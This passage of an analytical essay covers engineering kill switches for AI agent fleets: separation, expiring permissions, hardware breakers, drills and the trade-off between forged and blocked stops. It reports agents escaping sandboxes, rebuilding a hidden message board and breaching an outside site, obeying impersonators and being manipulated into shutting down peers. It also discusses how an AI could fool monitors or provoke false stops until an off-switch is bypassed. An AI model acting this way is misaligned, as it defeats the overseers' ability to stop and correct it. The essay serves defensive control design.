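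The fleet fails the first requirement in every row of the table. The second requirement is stricter than the American bill, which would let a model keep running while its developer repairs a broken switch. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data from any company, so they don't estimate how likely any of these failures is. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a government guide, also recommends system-theoretic methods for analysing the security of agents.

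### Separation

A stop service that runs on its own machines keeps working if the agents' platform crashes or receives a faulty update. Separation is more valuable against an adversary because it also limits what the agents can reach. In the chemical reactor example, once the AI system replaced the control system, its chance of getting through to the safety system had to stay below about 0.4%. A stop service that shares a login service with 1,000 agents is very unlikely to meet that limit.

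On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises companies to separate the agents' programs, the supporting infrastructure and the inference servers from one another where possible. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials that cover only its task. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* adds that a proxy can insert a credential into an agent's request so that the agent never holds it. The network should refuse connections by default, and nobody should be able to alter the logs.

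For the fleet, this means giving the stop service a login system, network and administrators separate from those of the agents' platform. It also means controlling who writes the stop service's code. Carlucci and colleagues require that monitoring tools be independent of the system they check. A company whose agents write most of its software would have to have people write the off-switch's code and keep it out of the repository the agents work in.

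The monitor can't be completely separated from the agents, because it has to read what they write. A one-way link prevents an agent from logging in to the monitor, but the agent could still send text that persuades the monitor that nothing is wrong.

### Stopping when permission runs out

On a train with automatic air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. The equivalent for the fleet is a permission to run that expires unless the stop service keeps renewing it, so the agents stop if the service crashes or the network fails.

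If a system needs regular permission to keep running, an adversary who wants to keep it running has to forge that permission, which is usually harder than blocking a stop command. The satellite television hackers defeated a stop command by blocking it. If the decoders had needed a fresh permission every day, blocking messages would have switched them off.

The rule also helps against an opponent who waits for a hidden failure. Over ten years, the single channel in the earlier example had an 8.4% chance of failing silently at least once. If nine in ten of those failures stopped the fleet instead, that chance would fall to about 0.9%.

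OpenAI introduced a system of this kind, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job gets an ID and sends it with each request to a model. The inference server then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a researcher or a monitor has terminated the job, the servers reject its requests. If Control Room is unavailable, they reject requests from every job. OpenAI put the check in the inference servers because researchers' code varies widely and changes often.

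A terminated job can keep getting output for up to 35 seconds, because a caching layer that handles the volume of requests delays the termination. In that time, a fleet of 1,000 agents, each acting every five seconds, could take 7,000 more actions. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Permissions therefore have to be short-lived, valid for only one job, and signed with a key that the agents can't reach. Otherwise, an agent might borrow another job's ID and keep running under it. The designer must also make sure that stopping is safe at any moment. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop that arrives after an operation has deleted the old data but before it has written the new data. If agents stop whenever they lose the signal, outsiders can also easily halt the fleet by blocking it.

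### Ten runs of the same monitor

A second copy of a monitor or a stop service protects against a crash, but it may add almost nothing against an attack that gets past the original. In a report on the risks of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic described running its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

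By those figures, a single run caught at least 23% of the attacks. If the runs had been independent, about three of the 40 attacks would have escaped all ten, but 20 did. An adversary that knew which 20 would use only those. An eleventh run of the same monitor would have added little, though the monitor has probably improved since.

Diversity is the usual remedy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company combines detectors that inspect a model's internal activity with AI investigators that read its reasoning and actions. The company says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The two methods are quite different, so the detectors might still catch an agent that writes innocent-looking text. But the detectors run first and pass suspicious cases to the investigators. In such an arrangement,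 the investigators never receive the cases the detectors miss, so the designer should also send them a random sample of everything else.

The operator of a fleet of AI agents could halt them by refusing their requests at the inference servers, disconnecting their network, or cutting their power. Any one of these should be enough to stop the agents, and none should be able to cancel another. They also need separate credentials, or one stolen administrator password could defeat all three.

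Perez proposes that companies be legally required to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where somebody could halt it. He would also give authorities the power to order a stop at the infrastructure level.

### A device with nothing to rewrite

The final element in a process plant is often a valve that a spring closes when the air supply fails. It has few ways to fail, and a technician can test them all. Its main advantage against an adversary is that it has no program to rewrite, unlike the safety controllers that the Triton intruders could rewrite at the Saudi plant.

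For the fleet, the nearest equivalent is a circuit breaker on the power supply or a physical disconnect on the network cable. Many power strips in data centres contain small computers that accept commands over a network, so the designer has to check that the breaker doesn't contain one too. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that kill switches have to be in the hardware. He said that software safety work assumes somebody can pull the plug, and that "the models are really devious" (TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*).

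A breaker stops only the copies of an AI system running in its building. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. This could also stop copies elsewhere. Axios notes that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated workarounds, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. A licence check is also far more complicated than a breaker, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes this rule work.

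The breaker also stops everything, including unrelated jobs, and may destroy evidence in the machines' memory, so people will hesitate to use it. The operator therefore needs a more selective stop for ordinary cases, with the breaker as an independent backup.

### Tests on busy agents

Proof tests find hidden faults, but they don't reduce the chance that an opponent watching the channels will eventually find one that has failed. Asking an idle agent to stop is also weak evidence of whether it would resist. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a better test, the stand-down drill. An organisation tells its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity.

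The fleet's operator should run such drills on production machines, without notice, while agents are in the middle of a task. Some drills should include a red team that plays the role of the agents. The operator should also keep the test schedule and results out of the agents' reach, since an adversary could use a record of broken channels to choose when to act.

A real alarm can reveal problems that drills have missed. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a gap in its network filtering to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and the staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.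 A full drill would probably have found both problems.

### From alarm to confirmation

The five steps can take very different amounts of time. In the September case, noticing took 15 minutes and deciding took most of an afternoon. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that Control Room's 35 seconds begin only when the instruction to stop arrives.

Detection has improved since July. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This is good evidence that the monitoring would catch the same attack again, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different one, because OpenAI already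 knew what this attack looked like.

OpenAI's emergency procedure makes stopping the default decision, much as air brakes engage when pressure is lost. When a highest-priority alert arrives, the safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But a person still has to carry out the pause. If everyone on duty is asleep or assumes a colleague is handling the alert, the agents keep running. Under a stricter version, software would pause the agents after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared the alarm.

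People can fail at this step even when the stop is simple. Perez recounts how a man became caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. An AI company must also decide who may press the button. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety frameworks name somebody who may deploy a model before its audit is finished, but nobody who may pause or restrict a model.

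They also require a company to slow an agent down, or hold back its output, whenever it works faster than its overseers can respond. For the fleet, the operator could freeze a flagged agent as soon as the alarm sounds and let people decide afterwards whether to end it or release it. The operator would then lose half an hour's work to a false alarm, so it could use a more sensitive monitor.

The command then has to reach the right target. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, and says the command works even if the agent tries to evade it. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways such a command can fail. A cached credential may keep working after the company has revoked the original, and the scheduler may have moved the agent to another machine. Some shutdown methods also wait for the program to close itself, so an unresponsive program can keep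 running indefinitely.

Even if a stop command reaches an agent, it may not stop everything the agent has started. For example, a flagged agent might already have started helper agents on other machines, left a script that uploads files every hour, and sent a payment order to the accounts system.

| Action | The agent | Its helpers | The upload script | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's program | Stops | Continue | Continues | Goes ahead |
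| Refuse its job ID at the inference servers | Program runs on without a model | Lose the model only if they share the ID | Continues | Goes ahead |
| Cut its machine's network | Loses the model | Continue | Runs but can't upload | Goes ahead |
| Cut its machine's power | Stops | Continue | Stops, but may return when the machine restarts | Goes ahead |

Control Room works at the inference servers, and CIOL notes that a research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. The example in the first section required every process belonging to the agent to end within 60 seconds. Control Room would act within that time but wouldn't meet the requirement by itself.

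None of the four actions recalls the payment. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* uses a similar example to argue that a business must also find out whether an instruction is pending, completed or still possible to cancel. Stopping the agent itself may also take several steps. The NCSC says an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean restricting network access and breaking the link to the model as well as ending the program.

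The operator should probably cut the network first. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent may notice an approaching shutdown and act in its last moments, and it can do less in that time if it is disconnected. The operator can then refuse the job IDs of the agent and all its helpers, freeze their programs for investigators, and revoke their credentials. This works only if every helper carries a record of which agent started it.

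To confirm the stop, the operator needs evidence that the agents couldn't have written, such as traffic counts from the network equipment. OpenAI's first response shows why. Its security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared software store, which also wiped the message board the agents had been using. The response leaders didn't know the board existed. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet.

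Out-Law reports that when a British institute detected unauthorised activity during tests of AI models, it ended the tests and quarantined the test environments, then disabled all users' access to the models later the same day.

### Managing without the AI

An operator may be able to stop a fleet of agents but not dare to if the agents run payroll or keep a hospital's records up to date, because stopping them would also do harm. Perez argues that failure is normal in systems this complex and tightly coupled, and that the law should also provide for the stop itself failing. His proposals include redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

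In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing 19 days later. A business that could work only with those models would have been badly disrupted, and its managers would have had good reason to oppose the next stop.

OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a monitoring model runs on the same inference servers as the models it watches, an emergency stop at those servers also switches off the monitor, just when the operator needs to know whether anything is still running. The final checks and the power breaker should therefore work with every AI model off, and the people on duty should have practised using them that way.

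### Removing the adversary by design

A developer could try to build an AI system that has no reason to attack its off-switch, instead of defending the switch. This approach has the same appeal as inherent safety in a factory.

OpenAI's investigation points to a modest version of this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, so they kept trying increasingly risky methods. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in that test more than 100-fold. Measures like these reduce *a* but don't change *q*.

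Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the more radical idea of giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down. Useful work would be a secondary goal, for when the system can't achieve the first. He credits the idea partly to earlier work by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson.

The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, with a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button between them. The developer makes the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability worth worrying about is enough to break out of it. For example, a developer who fears that the system will gain unrestricted web access sets up a public website, tells the system about it, and arranges for a single visit to shut the system down. A system too weak to reach the site gets on with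 its work, while one that can reach it has no reason to do anything there except trigger the shutdown.

Conitzer describes a system by a list of capability levels and states an informal theorem. For every dangerous list *c*, he assumes that there is a lower list *a* (unrelated to the *a* in the earlier formula) for which four things are true:

- Any system with at least the capabilities in *a* can break out of the inner sandbox.
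- Developers will test some system *b*, with capabilities between *a* and *c*, before they try anything stronger.
- System *b* will immediately break out and press the button.
- Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

It follows that nobody ever builds a dangerous system. Anyone trying to build one would first test a system like *b*, which would shut itself down, and they would stop there.

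The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions, which Conitzer acknowledges are strong. The first requires developers to think of every dangerous ability in advance. The second rules out large jumps in ability between models. If the inner sandbox opens at a score of 60 and danger begins at 80, a developer who goes from a model at 50 to one at 85 gets no warning. Jumps of that size are plausible, given how far GPT-6 Astra outdid GPT-5.6 Sol on the easiest of Irregular's security tests.

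The assumption that the system will immediately press the button is the hardest to check. Training may produce a system that appears to have the intended goal in every test but pursues a different one elsewhere. Even a system with the intended goal might delay while it makes its shutdown more certain, create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or help similar systems shut down in the hope that they would do the same for it. Thornley's First Theorem also suggests that such an agent might misbehave to make people press a button. That would raise the rate of demands *d* from the first section, so the ordinary off-switch would have to be more reliable.

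The last assumption concerns people. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. If it does this often enough, the safety valve no longer protects anyone. Conitzer also considers a system that works well for years, until the world depends on it, and then finds a way out.

He presents the idea as one tool to combine with others and warns against drawing false confidence from it, which seems right. Such a goal might make some systems safer, but an engineer who can't verify the goal shouldn't lower *a* because of it. The system would still need the separate credentials, expiring permissions and power breaker.

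## What if the attacker wants the system to stop?

An adversary that wants the AI system to stop only has to operate the off-switch, not defeat it. One night in late August 2023, somebody broadcast a forged emergency-stop signal to trains near the Polish city of Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to the transport news site CFTS. The radio system used no encryption or authentication. Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways* quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that anyone with $30 of radio equipment could send the three tones that trigger the brakes.

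More forged stops followed in other parts of the country. Notes from Poland (2023) reported that police arrested two men they accused of sending the signal three times in one morning. A cybersecurity website thought the incidents were most likely a prank. Similar incidents had happened before. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* (Zubrzycka-Wasil) reports that unauthorised stop signals disturbed Polish rail traffic at various times between 2020 and 2023.

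### When stopping does the harm

Safety engineers count a spurious stop mainly as lost production, which is reasonable for a machine with a blade. But a note to IEC 61508's clause on hazard analysis, reproduced in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, advises designers to consider whether activating a safety function, for a good reason or by mistake, creates a new hazard. Any such hazard may need its own safety function.

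Perez describes a case in which shutting down a locomotive led to 47 deaths. In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive to keep up the pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. Nobody had noticed that the engine was also helping to hold the train. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded.

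An AI service can have the same kind of hidden safety role, for example if a hospital uses it to catch dangerous prescriptions or a company uses it to watch for intruders. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a kill switch could leave its users without AI's help against cyberattacks. An intruder might therefore forge a command to stop the defending model before breaking in.

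Security vendors advise companies not to depend on a single AI provider, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. This limits the harm from a wrongful stop, but it can also make a justified stop less effective. Thinh Nguyen, a colleague of Bambauer's, told USA Today that the program around a model can switch to another company's model when the first becomes unavailable. A rogue agent could use the same fallback as the hospital. The operator should therefore keep control of this fallback outside the agent's program, so that a stop ordered for safety reasons also blocks the other models.

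### How far one order reached

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how many people a single stop order can affect, though this order came from a government rather than an attacker. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

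The order was aimed at only some users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no narrower stop that it could trust, so it cut off every user. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the recall as affecting a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models stayed available.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the evidence justified a stop. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders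 can't easily weigh the two positions.

Restarting took much longer than stopping. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Perez notes that the laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based return.

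Anyone who could forge a shutdown order, or take over the account that carries it out, could stop everything a real order could. A company that receives an urgent order with few details needs a way to confirm the sender within minutes, such as calling a number both sides agreed on in advance.

### Forging a stop and blocking one

Requiring several channels to agree makes a forged stop harder, but it also makes a genuine stop easier to block. Suppose an attacker can forge a stop on any one channel with probability 0.1 and block a genuine stop on any one channel with probability 0.1, independently of the other channels.

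If an attacker has a 0.1 chance of forging a stop signal on each channel, the same chance of blocking a genuine one, and the channels are independent, the risks depend on how the channels are combined. When either of two channels can stop the system, a forger needs to succeed on only one, and the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Blocking a genuine stop requires defeating both, and the chance is 0.1² = 0.01. When both channels must agree to stop the system, the two figures swap. With three channels and a majority vote, either attacker must defeat at least two, and the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

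| Arrangement | Forged stop succeeds | Genuine stop blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two can stop the system | 19% | 1% |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any of these, if one exploit works on every channel | 10% | 10% |

The last row shows the common-cause problem again. If half of the attacker's methods worked on every channel and the other half on one channel at a time, the figure for the majority vote would be 6.4% instead of 2.8%.

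These figures are also for a single attempt. Blocking matters only when somebody is trying to stop the system, but an outsider can try to forge a stop at any time. If ten forging attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 25% against the majority vote and 88% if either of two channels is enough to stop the system. Operators therefore need to detect failed forgeries and fix the vulnerability before the next attempt.

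Frequent false stops also make people less willing to keep the switch connected. An engineer who has restarted a service four times in a night may well bypass the channel that keeps stopping it, which would leave one fewer channel for stopping the AI system when necessary. An AI system could try to disable its off-switch this way, by causing false stops until someone bypasses the switch.

### Silence on the line

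The permissions in the previous section expire unless the stop service renews them. Blocking the renewals doesn't help an agent that wants to keep running, but it is all an outsider has to do to stop the system. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because the outsider can jam the signal without forging anything. When the renewals stop arriving, the receiving equipment can't distinguish between a crashed stop service, an outsider flooding the network, and an agent that has cut the line.

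Longer permissions keep the service running through short interruptions, but they give a hostile system more time to act. If a permission lasts ten minutes, an outsider has to jam the renewals for up to ten minutes to cause a stop. In those ten minutes, a fleet of 1,000 agents, each acting every five seconds, could take 120,000 actions after losing contact with the stop service. One-minute permissions reduce that to 12,000, but a one-minute network fault can then halt the fleet.

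Another option is to have a person check the alarm. On current British trains, Perez explains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where passengers can leave safely. This limits what a malicious passenger can do. The operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

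But the check takes time, and people may not wait for it. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An AI operator who has a person check an alarm before the system is stopped should at least confirm immediately that someone has received it, because staff may otherwise start pulling cables.

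### A credential on the stop button

An AI agent may obey a stranger who asks it to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, then invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete its files and reassign administrator access.

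An attacker can also use one agent to try to shut down others. In another of these tests, a researcher persuaded the same agent to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a "security test day" on which the agent was to make other agents shut down, and the agent sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it do so.

It isn't enough to check a name or to check that a message arrived intact. American trains use a radio link to send brake commands from the front to a device at the rear. Each message carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents to reveal accidental errors. But an attacker with a software-defined radio can calculate a valid checksum too. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, a US government advisory, warns that an attacker could use this weakness to stop a train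 suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no such attack when it last revised the advisory in September 2025.

A secret key would stop this attack, because only someone with the key could produce a valid command. A key can also make an AI agent more willing to obey a genuine command, as happened with Fable 5 in the tests by Biyani and colleagues.

Requiring signed stop commands also lets an attacker block a stop by attacking whatever checks the signatures. Suppose either of two channels can stop the system, and signatures cut the chance of forging a stop on one channel from 10% to 1%. The chance of a forged stop succeeding then falls from 19% to about 2%. Suppose also that an attacker has a 5% chance of disabling a login service that checks signatures. If each channel has its own service, and the attacker has to defeat each one separately, the chance of blocking a genuine stop rises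 from 1% to about 2.1%. If both channels share a service, it rises to about 6%. With separate services, two signed channels protect better against both forged and blocked stops than three unsigned channels with a majority vote.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that control physical equipment, puts human safety first: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It recommends strictly controlling access without hindering the people who operate the equipment. By this principle, a blade's stop button clearly shouldn't require a password. The principle is less helpful for a hospital's AI service, where leaving out the password could also impair safety.

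Fear of false stops can lead designers to make a stop button too hard to find or use. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise the stop buttons on its escalators because officials worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

A credential also doesn't protect against somebody who controls the stop legitimately. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes 30 Polish trains that wouldn't run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by the competitor found software that immobilised a train if, for example, it spent more than ten days at certain coordinates, which matched the locations of rival workshops. They suspected the manufacturer had programmed the faults deliberately. Buyers of AI chips that run only with a valid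 licence would face a similar risk from whoever issues the licences.

### Which adversary to fear more

The right arrangement depends on how often each adversary tries and how much harm it does when it succeeds. Let *F* be the yearly cost of forged stops if every attempt succeeded, and *B* the yearly cost of blocked stops if every attempt succeeded. Using the unsigned channels from the table, the expected yearly losses are:

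- Either of two: 0.19*F* + 0.01*B*
- Both of two: 0.01*F* + 0.19*B*
- Two of three: 0.028*F* + 0.028*B*

The majority vote has the lowest expected loss unless *B* or *F* is more than nine times the other. Either channel should be able to stop the system if *B* is that much larger, and both should have to agree if *F* is.

Suppose outsiders try to forge a stop for a fleet of coding agents once a year, and a wrongful stop costs $100,000 in lost work. The agents try to block a genuine stop once in ten years, and a failed stop costs $50 million. *F* is then $100,000 and *B* is $5 million, so the operator should let either channel stop the fleet. That gives an expected loss of $69,000 a year, compared with $951,000 if both channels must agree.

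Suppose a hospital service has the same attack rates, but a wrongful stop does $100 million of harm. *F* is now 20 times *B*, and the operator should require both channels to agree. The expected loss is then about $2 million a year, compared with $19 million if either channel alone can stop the system.

The assumption that both adversaries are equally good at attacking a channel favours the majority vote. An AI system with inside access might block each channel half the time. A majority vote would fail to stop it 50% of the time, no better than a single channel. Requiring both channels in a pair to agree would fail 75% of the time, and letting either one act alone would fail 25% of the time. In the hospital example, requiring both to agree would still give the lowest expected loss, but that loss would rise to $4.75 million, mostly from blocked stops. The hospital would benefit more from separating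 the AI system from the channels than from changing the vote.

An operator can set different rules for different stops. It could let any engineer on duty pause a single agent, since a forged pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. Halting the whole hospital service could require signed commands from two people, along with a backup that staff can switch to.

The stop can also happen in stages. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. A hostile AI system could use such a grace period to do more damage. The hospital could therefore immediately cut the system's access to outside networks and administrative tools, and leave only the prescription check running until pharmacists take it over.
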